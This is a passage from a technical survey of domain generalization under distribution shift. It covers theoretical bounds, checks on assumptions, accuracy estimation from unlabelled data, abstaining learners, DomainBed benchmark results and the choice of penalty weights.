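The learner in their theorem minimises the highest error on any training domain, much as group DRO does. It needs enough examples from each domain to estimate the errors of all predictors to within some ε, and the best predictor must beat the threshold by an extra 2ε. If the domain shattering dimension is d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of failures is at most a constant times

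(d · log²E + log(1/δ)) / E.

The proof uses a ghost sample of domains. Suppose we draw 2E domains and choose half at random for training. If a predictor fails on more than a fraction γ/4 of the 2E domains, the chance that none of its failures are in the training half is at most (1 − γ/4)^E. The dimension limits how many patterns of passes and failures the learner can choose from, so the chance that any pattern with this many failures has none in the training half is also small.

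The constant is unspecified. If it were 1, then for d = 4 and 95% confidence, 100 training domains would limit failures to 88%, and 10,000 would limit them to 3.4%. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/E, so the upper bound can be improved by little more than the factor log²E. The two bounds aren't exactly comparable, because the lower bound uses a stricter error threshold and adds a few domains to the family. Some such addition is necessary because, if the domains have no inputs in common, a learner that knows the family can combine each domain's best labels in advance and needs no training domains, even if d is large.

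For a class of VC dimension V, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order V log(1/α), and some classes reach this limit. Any class learnable from examples in the ordinary sense is therefore also learnable from domains. The logarithm appears because many domains can differ by small amounts. Thresholds on the whole numbers have VC dimension 1, but the construction by Dwork and colleagues gives four shattered domains for α = 0.01 and seven for α = 0.001.

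The dimension can also be far below this limit. Suppose the hospitals fall into three types, each with a representative hospital, and no predictor's error differs by more than α/2 between a hospital and its representative. Then d is at most 3, even if the types are very different from one another. This requirement is weaker than the first position's. However, like the VC dimension, d is hard to compute in general.

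### What representation penalties add

So far the bounds have favoured simple predictors but given no special role to invariance penalties. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, derive such a role from mutual information. Let I be the mutual information between the features φ(x) and the domain, which measures how much the features reveal about the domain they came from. It is zero if the features have the same distribution in every domain. For losses between 0 and M, and a predictor chosen without using the test domain, the probability that the loss on a new domain exceeds the population average by ε or more is at most

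(M/ε) · √(I/2) + 2L*/ε,

where L* is the lowest average loss that any function of the features can reach. The average total variation distance between one domain's features and the pooled features is at most √(I/2), and Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability.

With M = 1, I = 0.005 and L* = 0.01, the chance that a new domain's error is at least 20 percentage points above average is at most 35%. Even with L* = 0, lowering this bound to 5% would require reducing I to 0.0002, so the features would have to contain almost no information about the domain.

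As in the first position, alignment can lower one term while raising the other. If the two domains in the earlier example on the line are equally common in the population, the feature map that reversed the labels has I = 0 and L* = ½, so the bound is vacuous.

Another theorem by Dong and colleagues compares the training domains with the population. Its bound includes the mutual information between the learned weights and each training domain, which is small if replacing that domain would hardly change the result of training. They propose to reduce it by penalising differences between the gradients of the loss in different training domains, and argue that this penalty and feature alignment are both necessary. But the bound also includes the average difference between a domain's loss and the population average, which does not shrink as the number of training domains grows. For a fixed predictor,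 the direct calculation with the 1/√E term therefore gives a much tighter bound when there are enough training domains.

A more basic difficulty with feature alignment is that the mutual information I depends on all the domains in the population, so minimising it requires samples from the test domains, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. They instead use the mutual information computed on the training domains, and argue that it is close to I if the learned weights depend little on any one training domain. But with four training domains, features that carry no information about which of the four they came from may still identify a fifth.

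Wang, Bai and colleagues instead use the geometry of the feature space to reduce the confidence term. Let K be a lower bound on the Ricci curvature of that space. For a sphere, this curvature increases as the radius shrinks. Let C be the largest average squared density ratio between the features of a permitted domain and the features pooled over the population. Their domain-level confidence term is of order

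√( (C − 1) · ln(2/δ) / (E · K) ).

An invariance penalty that brings the domains closer to the pooled distribution lowers C, and a more curved feature space raises K. The theorem requires K to be positive and C to be finite, so it excludes test domains with features that are too rare in the population as a whole. This is a form of the second position's coverage condition. The theorem also assumes covariate shift in the features, an assumption that alignment can violate.

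The improvement requires a curvature K above 8(C − 1). In the proof, replacing one training domain changes the gap between average and training error by at most 2√2 · √((C − 1)/K)/E, but for losses between 0 and 1, this change is at most 1/E even without an assumption about curvature. For C = 2, the curvature must exceed 8, and a curvature of 32 would halve the term, as would four times as many domains.

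The rescaling that cut the Jacobian penalty without changing any prediction also raises K, since dividing all features by 10 multiplies K by 100. But this theorem limits how much the loss may change per unit of distance, so a small, highly curved feature space helps only if the predictor does not become steeper.

Wang, Bai and colleagues placed the features on spheres of adjustable radius. On three image datasets, smaller spheres usually gave a smaller gap between training and test error, except when the test domain was the photographs in PACS. But a higher training error can also shrink the gap. They had found that a single small sphere made training difficult, so they used several spheres to restore the model's capacity.

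Some methods increase the variety of the training domains instead of making their features more alike. In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues divide the feature space into subspaces and analyse both strategies, which they regard as complementary.

### When the next domain is not a random draw

The most obvious objection is that deployment domains are seldom random draws. The hospitals that supply training data tend to be large research centres with good records, while the model may be most useful in small hospitals far away. Dwork and colleagues cite this problem as their motivation, but their theorem assumes that the training and test hospitals come from the same population.

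If the test domains come from another population, the distribution shift is between populations of domains, and the earlier remedies apply to it. Suppose a model fails in at most 3% of hospitals, and rural hospitals make up 5% of the population. If a health service uses the model only in rural hospitals, it could fail in 60% of them, because all the failures might be rural. The density ratio between the two populations of hospitals is 20, and it multiplies the share of failures just as it multiplied the error rate in the second position. If the original population included no rural hospitals, the model could fail in every rural hospital.

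The draws may also not be independent. If a hundred hospitals belong to five chains, and each chain has its own equipment and diagnostic rules, they may provide little more information than five hospitals. In the extreme case where hospitals in the same chain are identical and the chains are drawn independently, the confidence term is 0.55 instead of 0.12.

Even with perfect random sampling, the guarantee doesn't apply to a particular hospital. A limit of 3% failures holds for a hospital if we know only that it came from the population. Once we learn that it is rural, or uses an unfamiliar scanner, the relevant figure is the failure rate among similar hospitals, which the theorem does not bound separately. The 3% limit may be enough for a company that deploys a model at thousands of randomly chosen sites and can tolerate some failures, but a single hospital deciding whether to trust the model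 needs evidence about its own case.

Unlabelled data from that hospital might help. In the flow cytometry problem, every new patient supplies plenty of unlabelled cells, which a learner could use to adapt its predictor. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether such adaptation would let a learner succeed with fewer training domains than their lower bound requires.

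## Whether the assumption can be checked before deployment

Each of the five positions gives a guarantee only if its assumption about the test domain is true. The positions differ in how far a user can check that assumption before relying on the model. The table lists what a user can learn from each kind of data, and each column adds to the one before it.

| Assumption | Training data only | Unlabelled test inputs | Some test labels |
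|---|---|---|---|
| The test domain is close | Nothing about the test domain | Distance between the inputs | Joint error |
| Training covers the features that matter | Which feature values are rare in training | Coverage of the features the model uses | Whether labels agree where inputs overlap |
| The label depends on its causes in the same way | Whether this holds across training domains | Whether known causes stay within their training range | Whether it holds in the test domain |
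| The test domain lies in a stated set | How the training domains differ | Whether the inputs have shifted too far | Whether the labels have too |
| Domains are random draws | How error varies between training domains | Whether the new inputs are unusual | Whether the new error is unusual |

With only training data, a user can hold out one training domain as a stand-in for the test domain and check whether the assumption holds there. This can refute the assumption but not confirm it. For example, if the best predictor based on the label's supposed causes differs between training hospitals, either a cause is missing or the label does not depend on its causes in the same way everywhere. Even if the best predictor is the same in every training hospital, it could differ in the next one.

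Unlabelled test inputs allow more checks. A domain classifier can estimate both the distance between the training and test inputs and their density ratio. For a Wasserstein ball, comparing the average inputs is simpler, because the Wasserstein distance between two domains is at least the distance between their averages. If the average has moved by 0.2, the test domain lies outside a ball of radius 0.1. An unchanged average doesn't prove that the test domain is inside the ball, since the inputs may have shifted in other ways.

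The assumption that domains are drawn at random is hard to refute with few domains. If it holds, the new domain is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the domains, for example by how unusual their inputs are. With four training domains, the new one would rank as the most unusual one time in five by chance. Such a ranking can provide evidence against the assumption at the usual 5% level only with at least 19 training domains.

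None of these checks on inputs can detect concept shift or a large joint error, because the same unlabelled inputs are compatible with opposite labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that reweighting the training examples to bring the two domains' inputs closer together can greatly increase the joint error, which nobody would notice without test labels.

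If covariate shift holds, unlabelled test inputs can replace many training labels. The total amount of data needed can still grow without limit, but Ben-David and Urner found settings in which most of it can be unlabelled test inputs. The number of labelled training examples needed then depends on the VC dimension of the class, as it does without shift. This would suit a hospital that has millions of scans without diagnoses, though it would still have to assume covariate shift.

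### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a finished model's accuracy in the test domain is, in general, no easier than finding the best predictor for that domain. Even if we know the training distribution and the distribution of test inputs exactly, we can determine the test accuracy of every possible classifier only if our assumptions leave a single possibility for P(y|x) in the test domain. If they leave two, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. And if we know P(y|x), we also know the best predictor.

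Covariate shift and label shift are common assumptions that each leave a single possibility, but not the same one. Covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, which leaves one possibility only if the training data cover the test inputs. Label shift assumes that class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Garg and colleagues illustrate the conflict with normal distributions, and the medical scan from the third position also shows it.

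That scan is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, and 10% of the training patients have the disease. A model that predicts disease whenever the scan is positive has an error of 10%. In training, 18% of scans are positive, but at a new hospital half of them are. Under label shift, this means half the new patients have the disease, and the model's error is still 10%. Under covariate shift, a positive scan still means a 50% chance of disease, as it did in training, so the error is about 26%. The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates the error correctly in one case gets it wrong in the other.

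Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, average thresholded confidence, which estimates test error from the model's confidence in each prediction, such as the probability it gives to its chosen class. Suppose the model gets 8% of held-out training-domain examples wrong. The method finds the confidence level below which 8% of all the held-out examples fall, say 0.7. If 20% of the test inputs have a confidence below 0.7, it predicts a test error of 20%.

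This works well on many image datasets. On newly collected and artistic versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the version that measures confidence by entropy gave estimates that differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 points for the best earlier method. But when the test images showed types of object absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a known class, the average difference was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset.

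The method assumes that the model becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. In the pixel example, a network that has learned the XOR function could be just as confident on the test photos as on the training photos. The method would then predict almost no error, although every prediction is wrong.

Label shift can also be a reasonable assumption about learned features instead of raw inputs. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) make this assumption to monitor systems such as power grids, where the inputs are operating conditions and the label is whether the system breaks a safety limit. They train a feature map with a penalty that pushes the features towards a uniform distribution in the training domain. At deployment, their test raises an alarm if the features of the new inputs are too far from uniform. The test controls false alarms if safe and unsafe cases each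 have the same feature distribution as in the training domain. If this is only approximately true, the guarantee weakens gradually. The penalty helps the test detect danger, but the guarantee comes from the assumption and from how they set the alarm threshold.

### Searching for a critic that disagrees

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be too optimistic in most cases. When Rosenfeld and Garg compared methods on models trained without a domain-adversarial penalty, average thresholded confidence was off by 6.7 points on average, but it underestimated the true error in 70% of cases. Their own method, which trains a critic to disagree with the model on test inputs, is designed to give an upper bound on the error.

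For a model h and any other function g, let the disagreement discrepancy be

Δ(h, g) = P_test(h ≠ g) − P_train(h ≠ g).

If g is the true labelling function, Δ(h, g) is exactly the increase in error from the training domain to the test domain. That function is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the critic that seems to have the largest discrepancy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error(h) ≤ training-domain error(h) + Δ(h, critic) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)),

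where the first two terms are measured on n held-out examples from the training domain and m unlabelled test inputs. Suppose h has a held-out error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 20% of test inputs. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, the bound is 5% + 18% + 2.7%, or about 26%.

The remaining assumption is that the critic's discrepancy with h is at least as large as the true labelling function's. As Rosenfeld and Garg point out, this is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error, so a user can't verify it without test labels. They argue for it on the grounds that the critic is chosen to make h fail, while the true labels are not. The critic is chosen from the linear functions of the model's features or outputs, and earlier experiments suggest that such functions can often fit the labels well even after a large shift.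 Rosenfeld and Garg also construct a score from how the critic's accuracy changes during training. The score correlates with how tight the bound is, but they call it far from perfect.

The pixel example violates the assumption if the only feature is x₁ XOR x₂. This feature has the same distribution in both domains, so every critic based on it has zero discrepancy with the model. The bound is then 0%, but the true error is 100%. If the features also include the pixel's colour, a linear critic can give every test photo the same label while agreeing with the model on every training photo. That raises the bound to 50%, which is still too low.

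In the experiments described under the first position, the bound computed from the model's outputs nearly always held for models trained without a domain-adversarial penalty. But it differed from the true error by 15 points on average, more than twice as much as average thresholded confidence did. Computing the bound from all the features instead increased the average difference to 28 points.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) makes this success rate less reassuring. It proves that with more than two classes, the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use to train the critic can miss the critic with the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, so the resulting bound can be too low. Their loss compares the score of the class h chose with the average score of the others, although a single higher score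 is enough for disagreement. Marchant and colleagues instead penalise only the probability that the critic gives to the class h chose.

In repeat experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the old one almost 80% of the time. The bound also failed less often with the new loss at most confidence levels. But at the highest confidence levels, it failed more often than the stated δ with both losses. A better loss brings the critic closer to the best one in its class, but the class may not contain a critic whose discrepancy with h is as large as that of the true labels.

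### Learners that can refuse to predict

A learner can avoid some of these failures by refusing to make predictions it can't support. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let it abstain on individual inputs. The learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, and its algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a predictor h to the training data.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the remaining test inputs.
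3. Abstain on every input where the two functions disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no function disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the test inputs.

The proof assumes that the true function belongs to the class and is the same in both domains. If h makes no training errors, the true function agrees with it on every training input, so the algorithm considers the true function in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that the learner still accepts, the search would not have stopped. This is the same idea as the critic, except that the proof assumes the class contains the true labelling function.

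For a class of VC dimension d, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For any training and test input distributions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner accepts and misclassifies at most a share 2ε* of test inputs and abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution. For linear classifiers on five features (d = 6), a sample of n = 10,000 gives ε* = 0.22 at 95% confidence, which is hardly useful. A million examples give ε* = 0.026. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error and abstention rates together can't, in general, shrink faster than √(d/n), whereas without shift the error alone can shrink almost as fast as d/n.

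The theorem doesn't limit how often the learner abstains in the test domain, because no useful limit could hold for every shift. The abstention rate depends on coverage. In the earlier example, all of the clinic's patients are over 65, compared with 30% of the hospital's. If the learner trains on the hospital's data and abstains on at most 2.6% of the hospital's patients, it abstains on at most 2.6%/0.3, or about 8.7%, of the clinic's. If it trains on the clinic's data, it might abstain on every younger patient at the hospital. In the pixel example, it abstains on every test photo if the class includes both x₁ and the XOR function, whichever one it has learned.

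The guarantee becomes weaker when no predictor in the class is perfect. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a bound for this case. If the learner may abstain on a share r of training-distribution inputs, the share of test inputs that it accepts and misclassifies is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/r + ε.

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training-domain and test-domain errors of the predictor with the lowest joint error, and opt is the lowest training-domain error of any predictor in the class. If λ_train and opt are both 1% and λ_test is 2%, the bound is 22% plus ε for r = 10%, and 12% plus ε for r = 20%. The user can choose r, but nobody can estimate λ_test without test labels.

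### Rejecting the whole test domain

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues also has a computational problem. Each search requires finding the function with the fewest errors on a dataset, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for efficient algorithms by letting the learner reject the test domain as a whole. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

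- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its predictor has a test error of at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. But completeness only requires acceptance when the inputs have not shifted, so the learner may still reject a domain where its predictor would have worked. These conditions assume that one function in the class labels both domains correctly. If none does, the error limit becomes ε plus a constant times λ*, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ* is unavoidable.

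One of their algorithms compares the moments (averages of products of up to k input coordinates) of the training and test inputs. If any moment differs too much, it rejects the test data. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the prediction. This works for function classes in which every function lies between two polynomials that are close together on average. Matching moments ensure that the two polynomials stay close on the test inputs.

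*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to functions that a neural network can represent. If the learner accepts, the root mean squared error on the test domain is at most the sum of the lowest such error on the training domain, the joint error and ε. The labels must not have too many extreme values. For networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations, the algorithm runs in polynomial time under suitable conditions on the training inputs. However, the algorithm fits a polynomial by kernel regression instead of training a network, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an ordinary deep representation learner.

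The table compares what these learners can handle.

| Source | Functions | Training inputs | Learner may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2020 | Any class of finite VC dimension | Any distribution | Single inputs |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2023 | Linear classifiers and their intersections, decision trees, shallow formulas | Mostly Gaussian, or uniform over −1 and 1 | The whole test domain |
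| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025 | Neural networks of fixed depth with Lipschitz activations | Few extreme values | The whole test domain |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026 | ORs of ANDs, shallow circuits, combinations of a few linear classifiers | Uniform over −1 and 1, or log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian) | Single inputs |

Only the first row allows any training distribution, and it is also the only one without an efficient algorithm. These two facts are probably related. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without assumptions about the training inputs, rejecting whole domains is computationally as hard as abstaining on single inputs. For linear classifiers, either task is at least as hard as learning ORs of ANDs from examples, a long-standing open problem. Assumptions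 about the training inputs are easier to check than those about the test domain, because the learner has the training data.

Stavropoulos removes a different weakness. The usual limit for a learner that accepts is λ* + opt + ε. If the two domains are identical, λ* is twice opt, so the limit is three times the lowest possible error. He introduces the shift multiaccuracy error of h, which is the largest value, over all f in the class, of

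P_test(h ≠ f) − training-domain error(f).

Labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate this quantity. Now let f* be the predictor with the lowest joint error. The test error of h is at most P_test(h ≠ f*) plus the test error of f*. By definition, P_test(h ≠ f*) is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus the training-domain error of f*. Hence

test error(h) ≤ shift multiaccuracy error(h) + λ*.

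If opt is 5% and there is no shift, a learner that makes the first term negligible lowers the error bound from 15% to 10%. But the bound still includes λ*, and a learner can pass every test on its inputs and still have high error if the labels have changed.

### Labelling a sample from the test domain

The direct solution is to label some test examples. If m labelled examples are independent draws from the test domain, and the model was fixed before anyone used them, then with probability at least 1 − δ its observed error is within

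√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

of its true test error. At 95% confidence, this is 0.136 for 100 examples, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. The result requires no assumption about the shift, which may include concept shift, and it applies to any model, however large.

Even a small labelled sample from the test domain compares well with the methods above. At 99% confidence, Rosenfeld and Garg's bounds were 15 points from the true error on average. An upper bound from 100 labelled test examples would also be about 15 points too high on average at that confidence level, and it needs no assumption about a critic.

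*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses this approach for language models. Its bound for the training distribution includes a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe what the model learned. For a hypothetical 1,000-bit update, 10,000 training prompts and rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty adds at least 0.19 to the possible gap between observed and true reward. If the model is instead evaluated on m labelled examples from another distribution, and those examples played no part in choosing the model, the penalty is replaced by a term of order 1/√m.

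That condition matters if someone also uses the sample to choose a penalty weight. Comparing 20 models on the same 1,000 examples and reporting the error of the best increases the margin from 0.043 to 0.058. The guarantee also covers only the average error over the domain. If 5% of patients have a rare condition, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of these patients, and the margin for that group is 0.19.

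A more serious limitation is that the deployment domain must exist and be available to sample. A company can't label scans from a hospital it hasn't reached yet. Goldwasser and colleagues add that privacy rules may prohibit labelling, for example when the test data are private messages.

The domain must also stay the same after the test. If it later changes by a total variation distance of 0.1, the error can rise by 10 percentage points. Goldwasser and colleagues mention models trained on lung scans from before 2019, which could miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. A labelled test on scans from that period would not have revealed this. Later, unlabelled scans could have shown that the inputs were changing and that new labels were needed. But if doctors change their diagnostic criteria while the scans stay the same, only new labels can reveal the change.

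## Whether penalties lower out-of-distribution error in practice

A penalty can lower test error even if nobody can check the assumption behind it and the bound that inspired it is vacuous. The Jacobian penalty of Shui and colleagues raised accuracy on new image domains, and a well-chosen L1 penalty raised accuracy in the census experiment. But studies use different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the penalty weight, so a fair comparison would need to test the penalties under the same conditions.

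### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to run many methods under identical conditions. The version they published in 2021 has 14 methods and seven image datasets. Colored MNIST has three domains, Rotated MNIST and DomainNet have six each, and the others have four each. Each domain takes a turn as the test domain while a model trains on the rest. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

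They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and uses accuracy on the one left out. The third uses labelled examples from the test domain, which a real user wouldn't have. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Method | Held-out examples | Held-out domains | Test-domain labels |
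|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| DANN within each class | 65.6% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beats plain training by more than one point under any of these rules. However, CORAL leads by 1.8 points in their results with held-out domains, though they found no statistically significant improvement over plain training. They advised using either plain training or CORAL. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the accuracy of plain training by 3.7 points, more than any penalty did.

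The averages make IRM look slightly worse than it is. With selection on held-out examples, DomainNet alone accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points by which IRM trails plain training. IRM with a penalty weight of zero is plain training, so with a well-chosen weight it should never do much worse. Yet on DomainNet it trailed by 13 points even when the weight was chosen using test labels. The search probably included too few weights close to zero.

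### Newer benchmarks

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and used held-out examples from the training domains to choose settings. One of their eight specialised methods, JAT, applies an alignment penalty like DANN's to each kind of input and to the combined features.

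| Task | Plain training | JAT | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

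Dong, Li and colleagues call the gains over plain training marginal and note that no method wins throughout. Still, JAT had a higher average than plain training in all ten of their comparisons that used several training domains, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. It beat plain training more consistently than DANN did in DomainBed. But these gains are small compared with the remaining gap. On motor faults, JAT is 29 points below a model trained on the test domain. MOOSA, the best method on that task, gained 8.3 points from extra training tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, rather than from an invariance penalty.

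On DomainBed, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that a method that makes loss gradients similar across training domains beats plain training on all five datasets of real images, for example by 88.4% to 86.7% on PACS. However, this comparison used test-domain labels to choose the settings. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) also improved plain training without adding an invariance penalty, and some of their changes to the training procedure raised accuracy by more than two points.

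Large pretrained networks have raised out-of-distribution accuracy more than any penalty has. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fits a plain linear classifier to features from DINOv2, a family of image networks trained without labels. The classifier's average accuracy on PACS is 87.6% with a small DINOv2 network, 93.8% with a medium one and 96.1% with a large one, compared with 86.2% for CORAL in DomainBed. The paper's method, which gives the classifier a description of the domain, improves most of the models tested but adds little or nothing to the largest.

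Specialised methods can still help strong models. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP averages 62.5% accuracy across five DomainBed datasets without further training, and about 66.8% after plain training. Merging models trained on different domains raises this to 70.9%, though merging is a different technique from penalising differences between domains.

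Such results may overstate how well pretrained networks handle new domains. Internet images used for pretraining probably include many sketches and cartoons, so the sketches that PACS holds out are absent only from the last stage of training. High accuracy on them may therefore be due to coverage, as in the second position. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that leaked test data often compromise such evaluations. It also warns that forcing all of a pretrained network's features to be invariant could erase useful ones, so it encourages invariance only at the final classification layer. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several domains at once and using networks that were not pretrained on labelled images.

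### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

Colored MNIST shows why the penalty weight is hard to choose. Suppose the test domain is the one in which colour usually gives the wrong label. On held-out training examples, a predictor based on colour is right 85% of the time on average, and one based on the digit is right 75% of the time. Choosing the weight by accuracy on these examples therefore favours a value near zero, which produces the colour predictor, even though that predictor is usually wrong in the test domain.

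Holding out a whole training domain doesn't solve the problem, because a model that learns the colour rule in one training domain is still right at least 80% of the time in the other. That is more accurate than a model can be using the digit alone.

DomainBed's results fit this account. When settings were chosen using test labels, IRM averaged 67.7% accuracy over the three test domains of Colored MNIST, and plain training averaged 57.8%. When they were chosen using held-out training examples, the averages were 52.0% and 51.5%. IRM's advantage of about ten points almost disappeared because selecting on held-out examples favoured models that use colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same effect, in which models with high accuracy on held-out training examples do poorly in the test domain.

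Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every selection rule depends on an assumption about the test domain. Using held-out examples assumes that the test domain is similar to the training domains, as in the first position, while using held-out domains assumes that all domains are drawn from one population, as in the fifth. They therefore consider a method incomplete unless it specifies a selection rule. IRM is meant for large shifts in everything except the causal mechanism, so tuning it on held-out examples undermines the reason for using it.

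The evidence on which rule works better is mixed. Li and colleagues found that leaving out whole domains improved accuracy on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. In DomainBed, leaving out domains lowered the accuracy of plain training on the same dataset from 46.1% to 41.4%. Li and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to fixed features, while the DomainBed experiments retrained whole networks. With only three training domains, leaving one out also means judging each setting by a model trained on only two.

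Ye and colleagues derived a different rule from their theory of how much a feature's variation can grow. It chooses the model with the highest value of

accuracy on held-out examples − r₀ · average variation of the features across training domains.

The factor r₀ is the spread in accuracy among reasonably accurate candidate models, divided by the spread in their variation. Selecting models with this rule, rather than by accuracy alone, raised average test accuracy by 1.7 points on PACS, 1.0 on Office-Home and 0.6 on VLCS. Accuracy rose in nine of the 12 test domains, stayed the same in two and fell in one. The rule can't help if a misleading feature is equally reliable in every training domain, because that feature then has no variation to penalise.

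### When the best penalty weight is negative

For ridge regression, theorists can calculate which penalty weight λ would be best if the test domain were known. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) does this for large problems in which the number of features p is a fixed multiple of the number of examples n. The paper allows λ to be negative. A negative λ makes the learned coefficients larger instead of smaller. The objective may then have no minimum, but the usual formula for the ridge solution still works if λ is only moderately negative.

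A small example shows why this can help. Suppose there are two features, each −1 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first feature. The learner has a single training example, which can't show which feature matters. Ridge regression therefore gives both features weights of the same size,

c = 1/(2 + λ).

With no penalty (λ = 0), both weights have size ½. The model fits its example exactly, but having too few examples has shrunk the weight on the first feature to half of what it should be.

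At test, let the features be uncorrelated with mean zero and variances v₁ and v₂. The expected squared error is

v₁(1 − c)² + v₂c²,

which is lowest at λ = v₂/v₁ − 1. If the variances are equal, the best λ is 0. If the irrelevant feature varies twice as much as the relevant one, the best λ is 1, because a wrong weight on the irrelevant feature now costs more. If the relevant feature varies twice as much, the best λ is −0.5, which lowers the error from 0.75 to 0.67. Label noise pushes the best weight back up. In this last case, λ should be negative only if the noise variance is below one third.

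The theorem of Patil and colleagues for p > n follows the same pattern. Suppose the training features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The best λ is negative if the test variance in the direction of the true weights exceeds the average over all directions by enough to outweigh the noise. They also prove that under covariate shift the best λ is never negative in three cases:

- There are more examples than features.
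- The test features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.
- The true weights point in a random direction, with no direction more likely than another.

When the direction of the true weight vector is random, the best penalty weight is λ = (p/n)·σ²/α², where σ² is the noise variance and α² is the vector's expected squared length. This λ doesn't depend on the test inputs, so cross-validation on the training data finds it even under covariate shift. Patil and colleagues consider random directions unrealistic.

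Concept shift can make the best λ negative even with plenty of data. Patil and colleagues study regression shift, in which the true weights change but the input distribution does not. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, there is no noise, and the data are unlimited. Ridge regression then learns the training domain's true weights divided by 1 + λ. If all the true weights double in the test domain, λ = −0.5 gives exactly the right predictor, and if they halve, λ = 1 does. The training data contain no information about which change will occur.

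In an experiment on MNIST, Patil and colleagues predicted the value of handwritten digits and removed some digits from the test data. The best penalty weight λ was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 with one removed, 0 with two and −0.48 with three. The table gives 1.44 for four, but this appears to lack a minus sign, since the caption describes the weight as becoming steadily more negative. Li and colleagues' finding that new domains need a stronger complexity penalty therefore does not hold in general. Patil and colleagues also give no method for choosing λ from data, since their results describe the best weight for someone who already knows the test domain.

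Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, study a network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose last layer is trained with a ridge penalty of strength λ. As the network gets wider, its error can rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Choosing λ to minimise test-domain error at every width removes the peak, and widening the network then never increases the error, but choosing λ to minimise error on the training distribution leaves a peak under covariate shift. In the limit of infinite width, the best λ is the same for every covariate shift, so tuning it on the training distribution does no harm.

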